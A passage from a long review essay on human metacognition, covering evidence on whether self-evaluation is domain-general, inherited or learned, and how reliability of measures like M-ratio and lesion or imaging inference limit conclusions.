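| Dots and general knowledge | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| Dots and working memory | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Word pairs and general knowledge | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Word pairs and working memory | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| General knowledge and working memory | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.69 |

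The bias columns are not directly comparable, because the 2020 study measured bias as average confidence and the 2025 study measured it as average confidence minus accuracy. In both studies, the M-ratio correlation between dots and word pairs was the only one that might have been zero.

The M-ratio figures depend heavily on the statistical model. When Mazancieux and colleagues calculated each person's M-ratio separately, the correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.25, and only two of the six were significant. Their simulations suggested that the model is more accurate than separate calculation when each person does only 40 trials per task, as in their study. But *Towards a common conceptual space for metacognition in perception and memory*, a 2023 review by Mazancieux, Pereira and colleagues, warns that such models can also inflate correlations.

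Another problem is what the review calls spurious domain generality. A person who is tired or in a bad mood may do worse at every task and judge every answer less well, even if a different mechanism evaluates each one. Some of the apparent generality of sensitivity could also come from bias, because M-ratio is not completely independent of bias and people who are confident in one task tend to be confident in others. The review found no evidence for the strongest form of generality, in which one mechanism evaluates everything.

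In *Domain generality in metacognitive ability*, Lund, Correa and colleagues (2025) tried to remove several of these problems by specifying their analysis in advance and controlling for task performance. They estimated that metacognition in different tasks shares up to 15–20% of its variation, which corresponds to correlations of up to about 0.4. The weakest correlation was between two sets of general knowledge questions, one about nutrition and the other about the world economy. The two sets had the same format and difficulty, so if metacognition were a purely general skill, they should have correlated at least as strongly as any other pair. Lund and colleagues suspect the correlation was weak because people hold different beliefs about their expertise in each subject. Consistent with this, *Domain-specific updating of metacognitive self-beliefs* found that its 330 participants revised such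 beliefs separately for each subject.

The 2026 study *Metacognition in Decision-Making Across Domains and Modalities* compared more complicated possibilities, using ten tasks and between 253 and 547 people. A weak general ability plus separate modules for perceptual and cognitive tasks best described the results. An earlier experiment by Gilbert is consistent with this. Sachdeva and Gilbert (2024) report in *Intention offloading* that it found a correlation in metacognitive sensitivity between two visual tasks, but none between sensitivity on those tasks and any measure from a memory task.

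None of these studies asked people to evaluate arguments, and the few results on reasoning are mixed. Ackerman and Thompson report that people's overall confidence is consistent across reasoning tasks, but that their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is less consistent. Rouault and colleagues cite a study in which metacognitive sensitivity on a visual task did not correlate with sensitivity on a task that combined reasoning with mindreading. Fleming, however, reports a link between judgements about logic puzzles and metacognitive sensitivity on other tasks.

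### What carries over to reasoning

The perceptual findings probably apply best to the first few seconds of reasoning. A quick answer to the bat-and-ball problem comes with a feeling much like the confidence people have in a judgement about dots. People infer this feeling from imperfect clues and use it to decide whether to keep thinking, and a comparison between competing answers could explain much of it. Bias in confidence also carries over well, since people who are generally sure of what they see are often sure of what they know.

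Sensitivity carries over less well. If the 2026 study is right, and reasoning belongs with the cognitive tasks, a person's sensitivity when judging dots only weakly predicts their sensitivity when judging arguments. Training can also change bias without changing sensitivity. Ackerman and Thompson describe an experiment in which students who learned to solve difficult syllogisms became less overconfident but no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

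Findings about brain regions are the least safe to generalise. Anterior prefrontal damage impaired judgements about perception but not memory, and Mazancieux, Pereira and colleagues cite experiments in which magnetic pulses to the precuneus impaired judgements about memory but not perception. Since judgements about these two kinds of simple decision rely on partly different tissue, assigning the evaluation of reasoning to either region would be a guess. Researchers could test whether the anterior prefrontal region is involved by giving syllogisms to patients with damage there, and adjusting the difficulty so that they were right as often as healthy people. A lower M-ratio in the patients than in healthy people would suggest that the same mechanism also evaluates reasoning.

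Even that experiment would measure only confidence in the final answer. To repair an argument, a person also has to find the faulty step, and judging dots involves nothing equivalent.

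## Is the ability inherited, learned or taught?

An adult's ability to doubt an answer may be inherited, learned through trial and error, taught by other people, or some combination of these. For example, someone could inherit a signal that occurs when evidence is weak, discover that it often comes before a mistake, and learn from a parent to call it being unsure. Most people in the studies so far were adults with decades of learning and teaching behind them, so researchers have turned to twins, infants and training experiments to separate the contributions.

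### Learning what doubt feels like

In *Knowing Ourselves Together*, Heyes, Bang and colleagues (2020) argue that people learn an important part of self-evaluation from one another. Ten years earlier, Fleming, one of the co-authors, had thought his brain-structure results were consistent with natural selection having favoured metacognition. The argument covers only explicit metacognition, their term for conscious judgements that take up working memory and that people can usually put into words. They accept that infants may inherit a basic capacity for implicit metacognition, which a typist uses when slowing down automatically after a slip.

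Heyes and colleagues think people have three things to learn. One is to tell doubt apart from other feelings, such as fear of a bear from uncertainty about having seen one. People do confuse such feelings. In one experiment they cite, briefly flashing a disgusted face changed people's confidence in an unrelated visual task. In another, beta blockers, which dampen bodily arousal, improved metacognitive sensitivity. Other people can help by naming the feelings, as when a coach tells a nervous athlete that they are keyed up rather than unprepared. Heyes and colleagues suggest that even peek-a-boo may help. The child is sure of the adult's face when it is visible and unsure when it is covered, but is surprised both when it appears and when it disappears, so the child can learn that surprise and certainty are different.

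People also have to learn what the feelings mean. They usually judge a statement more likely to be true if it is easy to read. But when researchers made the true statements hard to read and the false ones easy, participants began to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. Schools teach something similar when they warn pupils that the obvious answer to a question may be a trap. A pupil who has learned this might be more suspicious of "10 cents" in the bat-and-ball problem.

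The third task is to communicate confidence. If one person says "sure" when they are 85% confident and their partner says it when they are 75% confident, they will give each other's opinions the wrong weight. Heyes and colleagues cite experiments in which pairs and groups quickly developed a common way of expressing confidence, and those that coordinated better made more accurate decisions.

The evidence about communication is convincing but unsurprising, since people have to learn the words for expressing confidence. The experiments on reading ease are harder to interpret. Heyes and colleagues count them as cultural learning because participants learned a pattern that the experimenter had arranged, but people could presumably learn the same pattern if it arose by chance. Classroom studies are more relevant. Teaching pupils to set goals, question themselves and interpret difficulty improved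 how much they learned from texts and in mathematics, and in some studies it also improved their metacognitive sensitivity.

Heyes and colleagues also suggest a stronger hypothesis, that cultural selection has shaped the skill. On this view, better ways of judging one's own thoughts spread because more people copy them, even if nobody understands why they work. They acknowledge that this hypothesis has less evidence. Students in the United States, Australia and New Zealand express more confidence in their decisions than students in Japan, Hong Kong and Taiwan, but that is a difference in bias, and Heyes and colleagues knew of no comparable research on sensitivity.

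They do make predictions that could prove them wrong. Children whose parents often ask "Are you sure?" should develop the skill faster, and adults who are good at imitation and mindreading should have higher sensitivity. People with high sensitivity should also be better at passing it on, a prediction they call critical. To test this, researchers could train one person to judge their own perception, then have that person work with an untrained partner on a memory task. If the partner's sensitivity improved, a mental skill would have passed between them, because the two tasks require different outward behaviour.

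The hypothesis mostly concerns what people do with signals of doubt rather than what produces them. Heyes and colleagues mention that culture might also bring together the processes for deciding and evaluating, but say there is no direct evidence on this. The rest of the hypothesis could therefore be right even if people inherit the mechanisms that generate the signals.

### How twin estimates work

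Twin studies can show whether people differ in self-evaluation because of their genes or because of the homes they grew up in. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds of twin usually grow up together. If G is the share of the differences between people that comes from genes, and S the share that comes from the environment twins have in common, then identical twins should correlate at G + S and fraternal twins at G/2 + S. Subtracting one from the other gives

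G = 2 × (identical correlation − fraternal correlation)

S = 2 × fraternal correlation − identical correlation

If the correlations were 0.4 for identical twins and 0.3 for fraternal twins, genes would account for 20% of the differences and the shared environment for another 20%. The remaining 60% would come from experiences the twins did not share and from measurement error.

*Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* sets out some of the assumptions behind these formulas. If parents treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, the estimate for genes will be too high. If people tend to have children with partners who are similar to them in the relevant genes, fraternal twins will share more than half of those genes, and some genetic influence will look like the effect of a shared home.

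Heritability measures how much of the variation between people comes from genetic differences, so even a perfectly accurate low estimate would not rule out an inherited design. Genes normally give people ten fingers, for example, but the heritability of finger number is low because many people with fewer have lost one in an accident.

### Twins in Beijing and Texas

Xiaohong Wan and colleagues at Beijing Normal University published a twin study of metacognition in *Cell Reports* in 2024. The study tested 251 people, including 65 pairs of identical twins and 55 pairs of fraternal twins (Dolan, 2024, *Metacognitive abilities may be more influenced by environment than genetics*). Participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and rated their confidence, without finding out whether they were right. In a second task, they estimated how confident their twin or another participant had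 been, using only how long that person had taken to answer.

Wan and colleagues found that the twins' similarity on both tasks owed more to their shared environment than to their genes. Wan suggested that parental nurturing and the values families pass on may explain this. He contrasted the result with general intelligence, for which he cited heritability of 50% to 80%. *The genetics of specific cognitive abilities* (Procopio, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) puts the heritability of general intelligence at about 50%.

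If he is right, this is the best evidence so far that upbringing affects metacognitive sensitivity. But Dolan notes that the study had modest statistical power. A rough calculation, using 65 and 55 pairs and the correlations in the example above, gives a 95% interval of zero to about 84% for the genetic estimate of 20%, and zero to about 73% for the shared-environment estimate of 20%. A study of this size can't rule out a large genetic influence, even if it suggests that the family matters more.

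Research on mindreading gives reason to be cautious about early heritability estimates. *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize Biology* lists heritabilities of 67% in 119 pairs of three-year-old twins, 15% in 1,116 pairs of five-year-olds and 12% in over 600 pairs of nine-year-olds. The children's ages may explain some of the drop, but the highest figure also came from by far the smallest study.

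The Beijing result would also be unusual because the twins were adults. *Nurture and Nonshared Environment in Cognitive Development* reports that the influence of a shared home on cognitive abilities falls to nearly zero by early adulthood, as young people become more independent. Metacognition could be an exception, perhaps because families teach lasting habits of self-questioning, but a larger study would be needed to establish that. Sensitivity scores are also unreliable, which lowers both twin correlations and makes any genetic or family influence look smaller than it is.

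*Genetic and Environmental Factors of Non-Ability-Based Confidence* (Vogt, Zheng and colleagues, 2022), a much larger study in Texas, instead measured confidence that ability doesn't explain. The researchers had 1,588 twins aged seven to 15 rate their own abilities and take standardised cognitive tests, then statistically removed the part of each child's confidence that the test results could explain. The remaining confidence was 9% to 28% heritable, and was higher in children who were more open, more emotionally stable and more persistent. Vogt and colleagues suggest treating it as a personality attribute.

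The Texas study therefore measured a kind of bias rather than sensitivity. It doesn't conflict with the Beijing study, because genes could have a modest effect on bias and little effect on sensitivity. Heritability estimates also depend on whether researchers control for actual ability. *Twins Assessing Their Own and Parental Intelligence* cites three studies that found heritabilities of 40% to 57% for self-assessed ability, but people's views of their own ability partly reflect how able they are.

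### Before anyone can teach it

*Behavioral and Neural Indices of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Preverbal Infants* (Goupil and Kouider, 2016) reports three experiments with infants too young to have been taught much.

In the first, 29 infants aged 18 months watched an experimenter hide a toy in one of two boxes. After a delay of 3 to 12 seconds, they pointed to the box they thought it was in and then searched it. The experimenter had secretly put the toy out of reach, so the time an infant spent searching could measure confidence, like the rats' waiting times. After the shortest delay, infants searched longer when they had chosen correctly. After longer delays they were mostly guessing, and the difference disappeared.

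In the second experiment, 22 infants sometimes received a box they couldn't open. They could ask their caregiver to open it or reach for the other box. They were more likely to stick with their choice if it was correct, but again only after the short delay.

The third experiment tested 55 infants aged 12 months by flashing a face on one side of a screen. When infants looked the wrong way, electrodes on the scalp recorded a negative voltage resembling the error signal in adults. It peaked after roughly 400 milliseconds, compared with about 100 in adults, and appeared only when the face had been on screen long enough for infants to see it.

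Goupil and Kouider consider whether infants in the first experiment searched longer simply because they remembered the toy better. If so, they argue, infants should have searched less overall as the delay grew, and there was no significant drop. But with only 29 infants, a real drop could easily have gone undetected. The error signal is better evidence for some form of monitoring, because the infants had no outside sign of a mistake. They could still have learned this monitoring, since a one-year-old has had a lot of practice at looking for faces.

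In another study by the same group, the 20-month-olds who asked a caregiver for help had also had plenty of chances to learn that asking works. *Growing Communicators* reports that toddlers sought information or help from their caregivers about five times an hour, which would be around 50 times in a ten-hour day. A child could inherit the signal of uncertainty and learn what to do about it from the caregiver's responses.

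Children can act on their uncertainty before they can reliably put it into words. Kim, Paulus and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children's Sensitivity to Their Own Ignorance in Informing Others*, tested whether three- and four-year-olds would tell another person what was in a box. The children's decisions reflected their own ignorance fairly accurately, but when the researchers asked them directly what they knew, they tended to overestimate their knowledge. This gap fits Heyes and colleagues' proposal that children learn from others how to report what they know. But the difficulty of answering the question may explain part of the gap, because three-year-olds have rated their confidence with some accuracy when they could point to pictures.

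### Can adults improve with practice?

If self-evaluation is a learned skill, one might expect feedback to improve it. Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, gave 61 people eight training sessions of 270 trials each. Participants judged which of two images was brighter and rated their confidence from one to four. A control group of 32 earned points for coping with harder images. The other 29 earned points for accurate confidence, using the rule

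score = 1 − (c − p)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the chance of being right that the rating stands for. M-ratio rose in the group that received feedback on its confidence and did not change significantly in the control group. The trained group's confidence scores also improved on a memory task they had not practised, but the results were ambiguous about whether M-ratio improved there too.

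Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, found two problems with this experiment. Participants earned no points for their ratings in the first session, and the meaning of the ratings changed after that session. At first, a rating of one meant "very low confidence", which most people would take as a guess. Under the points system, it meant being certain of having made a mistake, and a rating of two meant a one-in-three chance of being right. Someone who was right 75% of the time would average 0.64 points by always choosing two and 0.81 by always choosing three. Participants therefore had a good reason to raise their ratings even if they had become no better at noticing errors.

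It is less clear whether higher ratings could also raise M-ratio. Carpenter and colleagues ran simulations in which a general rise in confidence lowered M-ratio. Rouy and colleagues reply that people who mostly use the top of the scale have fewer boundaries between ratings to keep steady, which could make their ratings more informative. They reanalysed the original data and found that M-ratio jumped between the first and second sessions but did not reliably improve over the rest of the training.

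They then repeated the training with points in every session and a consistent scale. M-ratio did not improve, and the results were about six times as likely if training had no effect as if it had one. However, they tested only 18 people and compared them with the control group from the original experiment. The replication removes most of the support for the original result, but it doesn't show that such training can't work.

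A larger study also found no improvement in sensitivity. In *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, Haddara and Rahnev (2022) tested 443 people in a single session and another 75 over seven days, and told about half of them after each trial whether they had been right. Feedback made people's general level of confidence match their ability more closely but did not help them tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Unlike Carpenter and colleagues, though, Haddara and Rahnev gave feedback on the answers rather than the confidence ratings.

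Training looks more effective in the wider literature. Zhai, Yang and colleagues, in *Impact of Cognitive Training on Metacognitive Abilities*, combined 46 articles with 5,618 participants and found that training raised metacognitive efficiency, the quantity M-ratio measures, by an average of 0.62 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 73rd percentile. But the analysis combined very different kinds of training and included non-randomised trials. Results for individual methods are also inconsistent. Heyes and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which meditation improved people's judgements about their memory, while Zhai and colleagues mention a nine-month mindfulness programme that had no effect on metacognition in perceptual tasks.

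Adults can learn to adjust how confident they are, but it is uncertain how much a few weeks of practice can improve their sensitivity. Even if practice clearly failed to improve it, that would not show that sensitivity is innate. For example, adults find it hard to learn the sounds of a new language, even though children learn those sounds from other people.

### Is it mindreading turned inward?

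Heyes and colleagues raise the possibility that people first develop machinery for understanding others and then learn to use it on themselves. Philosophers have debated a similar idea for decades.

Peter Carruthers thinks people have a single system for understanding minds, and that it has no direct access to their own judgements and decisions. In his view, people have to infer these from what they can perceive, such as their behaviour, inner speech, mental images and bodily feelings. This would explain why people sometimes give false reasons for their own choices without feeling that they are guessing.

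Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich proposed in 2003 that people have a separate mechanism for monitoring their own minds. In the simplest case, it takes a belief, such as "it is raining", and produces another, "I believe that it is raining". This requires little more than copying, so it could work in someone who struggled to understand other people. But it explains only how people know what they believe, not how confident they are. For that, the mechanism would also need information about how likely the belief is to be true.

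Proust argues that some metacognition requires no concept of belief or knowledge. On her account, feelings of certainty, effort or familiarity can guide a person or animal directly, much as feeling unsteady makes someone adjust their balance. People can also use concepts to judge themselves.

The three positions suggest different results, although each leaves some room for interpretation.

| Evidence | Carruthers | Nichols and Stich | Proust |
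|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic people who find mindreading difficult | Worse at judging their own thoughts | Little or no worse | No worse when feelings are enough |
| Doing a mindreading task at the same time | Makes self-evaluation worse | Has little effect | Has little effect when feelings are enough |
| Brain imaging | Substantial overlap with mindreading | Mostly separate activity | Separate activity for feelings, perhaps some overlap for concepts |

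Brain imaging gives Carruthers the least support. Vaccaro and Fleming's meta-analysis found only limited overlap between the brain areas involved in mindreading and metacognition. In an experiment by Kapetaniou and colleagues, mindreading involved the precuneus and the right temporoparietal junction, towards the back and side of the brain. Metacognition mainly involved the frontal pole and a network linking the frontal and parietal lobes.

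In *The difference between metacognition and mindreading*, Li, Dai and Jia (2022) compared the two using very similar tasks. Thirty-four students learned 30 pairs of words, then predicted how likely they were to remember each pair and how likely someone they knew was to remember it. Light sensors on the scalp detected more activity in the right temporoparietal junction when students judged the other person, and more in the right fusiform gyrus when they judged themselves. But the sensors can't detect activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, where Vaccaro and Fleming had found most of the overlap. Carruthers could also reply that one system would draw on different information in the two cases, because students can search their own memory for a word but have to guess what someone else remembers.

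Two studies of autism, both co-authored by Carruthers, give his view more support. *Relationships between implicit and explicit uncertainty monitoring and mindreading* (Nicholson, Williams and colleagues, 2019) found that autistic participants did worse than others at reporting their uncertainty in words, but not on a non-verbal test of it. *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* (Nicholson, Williams and colleagues, 2020) found a similar pattern in autistic children and adolescents.

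Other results are less favourable to his theory. Carpenter, Williams and Nicholson (2019), in *Putting Your Money Where Your Mouth is*, had people bet on their own answers. Autistic adults bet as accurately as other adults of similar age and IQ, although they took longer to evaluate their answers. They might have used a slower strategy to make up for a difficulty, or they might have had no difficulty with accuracy. The cultural-origins hypothesis is another possible explanation for the children's results. If children learn about confidence through social interaction, an autistic child may learn less of what other people teach, even if judging oneself and understanding others depend on separate mechanisms.

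The dual-task experiments in the 2020 study are harder to explain that way, because they tested non-autistic adults who had already acquired both skills. Doing a mindreading task at the same time made these adults less accurate on the explicit test of metacognition but not on the implicit one. Nicholson and colleagues added other secondary tasks in a further experiment to check whether any distraction would have the same effect. They also found that people who were better at mindreading did better on the explicit test, and concluded that explicit metacognition and mindreading share some mental resources.

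This counts against Nichols and Stich if their monitoring mechanism is supposed to produce explicit reports by itself. Carruthers and Proust can both accept that people do the implicit test without mindreading, so the result does not settle their disagreement. Carruthers doubts that such a test measures metacognition, while Proust regards the feelings that guide behaviour in it as a basic form of metacognition. Whether or not it counts as metacognition, this ability is the part of self-evaluation most likely to be inherited, because infants and monkeys show something similar without being able to describe their thoughts.

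## Why has the question not been settled?

Some studies are too small to settle much, with samples such as seven patients, four rats or 65 pairs of identical twins. Repeating the same experiments with more people would help, but it wouldn't fix other problems that affect nearly all of the evidence. One is that several rival models of confidence fit the same behaviour. The others concern how researchers measure self-evaluation, what they infer from brain activity and brain damage, and how specialised tissue arises.

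### How repeatable are the scores?

Rahnev (2025) used six existing datasets to assess 17 measures of how well people judge their own answers, including M-ratio. To check that each measure detects poorer self-judgement, he lowered some confidence ratings by a point after right answers and raised some by a point after wrong ones. All 17 measures fell. Average meta-d′, for instance, fell from 1.14 to 0.98 when he altered only 2% of the ratings.

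Many of the measures also depended on how easy the task was. Meta-d′ was 2.47 standard deviations higher on easy trials than on hard ones, while M-ratio was 0.18 standard deviations lower. M-ratio therefore overcorrects a little for difficulty, but it is much safer than meta-d′ for comparing people or tasks when difficulty varies.

M-ratio's weakness is its low repeatability. In one dataset, 70 people did the same task on six days, and Rahnev calculated how well their scores on different days agreed, where 1 would be perfect agreement. With 400 trials a day, agreement was 0.84 for d′ and above 0.86 for average confidence, but only 0.42 for M-ratio. With 50 trials a day, M-ratio's agreement was only 0.16. A separate study of 25 people also found low repeatability.

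M-ratio looked far more reliable in a comparison of odd-numbered and even-numbered trials, with a correlation of about 0.85 for 100 trials. But neighbouring trials share the person's mood, alertness and strategy at the time, so this agreement doesn't show that the person would get a similar score next week.

*Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos, 2021) used a database of 6,912 people and found lower agreement even within an experiment. The correlation between two halves of a person's data was at most 0.6 with fewer than 400 trials in each half, about 0.7 with 400 to 600, and 0.85 with 600 to 800. Guggenmos calls this test-retest reliability, although no one returned for a second test. Rahnev thinks these figures are lower than his own because many studies in the database mixed different conditions.

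Guggenmos found that M-ratio was more consistent when people gave their answer and confidence in one response (0.83) than when they rated their confidence afterwards (0.51). But a single response leaves people no time to reconsider, so the more consistent design is a poor test of whether they notice their mistakes.

Sensitivity matters more for the question of a separable mechanism, but researchers need far more data to measure it than to measure bias, which is how confident someone tends to be. Bouleau, Lebreton and Jacquemet (2025), in *Large-scale experimental investigation of the reliability of confidence measures*, resampled data from 103 studies and 6,000 people, and found that estimates of a person's average confidence stopped becoming more reliable after about 50 trials. They describe these figures as an upper limit, since they did not test whether confidence is a stable trait. *Reliable,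 rapid, and remote measurement of metacognitive bias* reports a correlation of 0.90 between halves of the data after just 40 trials.

### What unreliable scores do to a correlation

Suppose the true correlation between people's long-term M-ratio and the volume of some brain region is 0.4. Measurement error makes the observed correlation smaller, as it does for correlations between tasks. If each person does 400 trials, giving M-ratio a reliability of 0.42, and the brain measurement has a reliability of 0.9, the expected observed correlation is 0.4 × √(0.42 × 0.9), or about 0.25. The table shows how many people a study would need for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation at the usual 5% significance level, based on Rahnev's day-to-day figures.

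| Trials per person | Reliability of M-ratio | Expected correlation | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both measures perfect | 1 | 0.40 | 47 |
| 400 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 128 |
| 200 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 186 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 235 |
| 50 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 339 |

The 2010 study that linked self-evaluation to the right anterior prefrontal cortex had 32 volunteers. In a sample that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be statistically significant. If the expected correlation were 0.25, a study of this size would usually miss it, and any significant result would exaggerate it. The 2010 study used a different measure, which had a repeatability of 0.73 in Rahnev's data. But Rahnev suspects that such measures look stable partly because task performance is stable. The 2010 study held performance almost constant, so its measure may have been less repeatable there.

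Low repeatability also limits twin studies. If M-ratio has a repeatability of 0.42, the scores of identical twins would correlate at only about 0.42 even if their underlying sensitivity were the same.

Poor repeatability is less of a problem for experiments that compare each person with and without brain stimulation, because these don't depend on stable differences between people. M-ratio may also change from day to day because the ability it measures changes. In that case, better measurement would not help much, and something as stable as the volume of a brain region could explain only part of how well someone judges their answers on a given day.

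Another measurement problem arises when a computer adjusts the difficulty to keep everyone equally accurate, as in the study of patients with frontal damage. Guggenmos notes that mixing easy and hard trials inflates M-ratio, and that patients whose concentration fluctuates may get a more varied mixture than healthy people. This would tend to raise the patients' scores, so it can't explain why the frontal patients scored lower.

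### What brain activity and damage can show

In imaging studies, researchers often infer a mental process from brain activity, which neuroscientists call reverse inference. When a region known to respond as people evaluate their thoughts also responds in a new experiment, the researchers conclude that the participants were evaluating their thoughts. This inference is weaker the more often the region responds to other things.

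The anterior cingulate and insula respond in so many kinds of task that their activity alone is weak evidence that anyone is judging a thought. Suppose a region is active in 80% of experiments on self-evaluation and 30% of others, and that one experiment in 20 is about self-evaluation. Out of 1,000 experiments, the region will be active in 40 of the 50 on self-evaluation and 285 of the other 950. If we know only that the region was active, the chance that the experiment was about self-evaluation is 40 out of 325, or about 12%. De Neys's claim that people detect their own biases relied partly on this kind of inference from brain activity.

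Evidence from brain damage can be misleading, even though it seems firmer because it shows what people can no longer do. Jonas and Kording (2017) demonstrated this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by applying the methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers already understood. They used an accurate simulation of the Atari games console's chip, which has 3,510 transistors, running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

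Researchers removed a chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped only one game. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two numbers, and the games presumably differ in which operations they need. No transistor is specific to Donkey Kong, though the usual logic would label one that way if Donkey Kong were the only game that failed without it.

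Recording from the chip was no more informative. In an earlier version of the paper, Jonas and Kording (2016) found a few transistors whose activity closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. None of the five they examined had a direct role in setting the brightness, and the correlation probably arose because activity differed between stages of the game. A brain region's activity could follow confidence indirectly too, for example because the region responds to how long a decision takes.

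Some of the best animal evidence has the same form as the Donkey Kong result. Monkeys needed area 9 to bet well on older memories and area 6 to bet well on recent ones. That doesn't show that either area evaluates memories. Area 9, for example, might supply something the monkeys need only when betting on older memories, such as information about when a picture appeared.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge several limits to the comparison between chips and brains. A large brain has far more functional specialisation than this chip, and a brain region is much bigger than a transistor. They accept that removing a larger piece, such as the whole graphics chip, might roughly separate one function from another, and that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. Experiments on confidence are closer to this than a video game is, because researchers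 can use accuracy to check everything except the rating. But to give a rating, people still have to remember the evidence, keep to a standard and pick a number, and damage could disrupt any of these.

*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a parable from 2014, describes a case where the same logic gives the right answer. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that someone has hit with a hammer, picks out the few with faulty video, and finds that all of them have damaged video cards. The video card is dedicated to video, although this finding would not explain how it works. But we can't tell from damage alone whether a brain region is more like the video card or the supposed Donkey Kong transistor.

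Damage to a brain area may impair self-evaluation even if the area only carries signals between other areas that do the evaluating. Similarly, cutting the cable between a video card and a monitor blanks the screen, although the cable doesn't produce the picture. It is hard to rule out this explanation for the patients with frontal damage, because several also had damage to connecting white matter. Studies of brain injuries can also miss an area that normally contributes to self-evaluation. The brain can reorganise after an injury, so a patient who judges their answers normally may once have relied on the tissue they lost.

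### Specialised parts that nobody designed

Better experiments might still find tissue dedicated to self-evaluation, but that tissue could have acquired its role through learning, as the brain's reading area does. Children, however, learn to read with a brain that evolved to do many related things. Artificial neural networks provide a cleaner test of what learning alone can produce, because researchers know exactly what they built in.

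In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (2022), Dobs, Martinez and colleagues trained networks to recognise both faces and objects. The networks separated the two tasks without being instructed to. According to MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, the early stages of processing remained general, while the final stages included parts dedicated to faces. "We didn't build anything face-ish into our network," said the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher, a co-author.

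*Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* trained neural networks to match altered versions of the same picture, without labels saying what the picture showed. Groups of units still came to respond selectively to faces and other categories, and silencing different groups damaged recognition in different, predictable ways. These networks pass much the same test as the reading area, though they have no evolutionary history.

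Similar specialisation appears in networks that make decisions. When researchers trained a single network of 256 units on 20 laboratory tasks, its units formed clusters that served different subsets of the tasks. One cluster specialised in tasks that required responding in the direction opposite to the signal. Another served two families of tasks. In one, the network compared signals shown together, and in the other, it had to remember the first signal until the second arrived. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* also found that networks learn building blocks specialised for components such as memory or categorisation, and reuse them across tasks.

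Learning might produce separate circuitry for self-evaluation if judging an answer requires something that other tasks do not, such as comparing the answer with later evidence. If judging mostly reuses the evidence behind the decision, judging and deciding might share nearly all their circuitry. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes a similar division in 20 networks that each learned five kinds of choice. Four kinds used largely overlapping patterns of activity. The fifth, in which the options appeared one after another, used a nearly separate pattern because it required memory.

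However, specialisation is not inevitable. Across 256 versions of the network that learned 20 tasks, the number of clusters ranged from two to 30. The number depended mainly on the rule for turning a unit's input into its output, and the researchers set that rule before training. By analogy, people could inherit properties of neurons that make specialised areas likely to form, without inheriting instructions for what those areas should do.

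Early selectivity also doesn't prove that natural selection shaped a brain region for its role. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* cites studies in which some units responded selectively to faces or to the number of items in a picture before the network had received any training. The network's connections were random, so neither learning nor selection could have produced this selectivity. A selective response in a newborn's brain might likewise result from chance wiring that the child later uses.

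These results show what learning can do, but not what it did in human brains. The networks also didn't have to judge their own answers. Webb and colleagues' network did, but the researchers had built a separate output for confidence into it.

### Which results would separate the three claims?

The three claims call for different experiments, and researchers could start on most of them now.

| Claim | Experiment | Result that would support it | Feasible now? |
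|---|---|---|---|
| Separable mechanism | Magnetic pulses to frontal and visual areas in the same people | Frontal pulses change M-ratio but not d′, and visual pulses change d′ but not M-ratio | Yes |
| Dedicated tissue | Recording and stimulation through electrodes already in patients' brains | One site responds selectively to self-evaluation, and current there disrupts only that | Yes, in a few patients |
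| Dedicated tissue | Pooling patients with similar frontal damage from many hospitals | M-ratio falls across several kinds of task, while other equally demanding abilities survive | Yes, but slowly |
| Inherited design | Tracking error signals in babies born early and at full term | The signals follow time since conception, not time since birth | Yes |
| Inherited design | Testing newly hatched animals whose whole experience researchers control | The animals act sensibly on uncertainty from the first trials | Probably |

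The stimulation experiment would meet Sternberg's standard of changing each of two parts of a process without changing the other. Several laboratories should run it together, with at least 400 trials per condition. They should fix the rules for excluding participants in advance, because a dispute over exclusions left the earlier replication attempt unresolved. The main risk is that the pulses won't reliably change anything. *Consensus Goals in the Field of Visual Metacognition* (Rahnev, Balsdon and colleagues, 2022) lists robust methods for manipulating metacognition as a long-term goal, which the 26 researchers involved did not expect to achieve for at least ten years.

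The electrode experiment would copy the one that briefly stopped a patient from reading. Researchers would look for a site that responds much more when people judge their answers than when they do other tasks of equal difficulty, then pass a weak current through it. If a patient could no longer tell right answers from wrong ones, but could still answer the questions, remember a phone number and plan a route, that would be better evidence for dedicated tissue than any study has provided so far. But doctors choose where to put the electrodes for medical reasons, so finding enough patients with electrodes in the right places could take years. The site might also only carry signals between other regions, so researchers would have to stimulate its connections too.

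Comparing premature and full-term babies would help to separate the effects of experience from those of maturation. A baby born two months early has had two extra months of looking and making mistakes by the time its brain is as mature as a full-term baby's. If the error signal depends on practice, it should appear earlier after conception in the premature baby. If it depends on maturation, it should appear at about the same time after conception in both. Premature birth can affect the brain's development, so researchers would need to study healthy babies born only moderately early. A signal that followed maturation would make an inherited design more likely, but the signal could still be a by-product of something else that matures.

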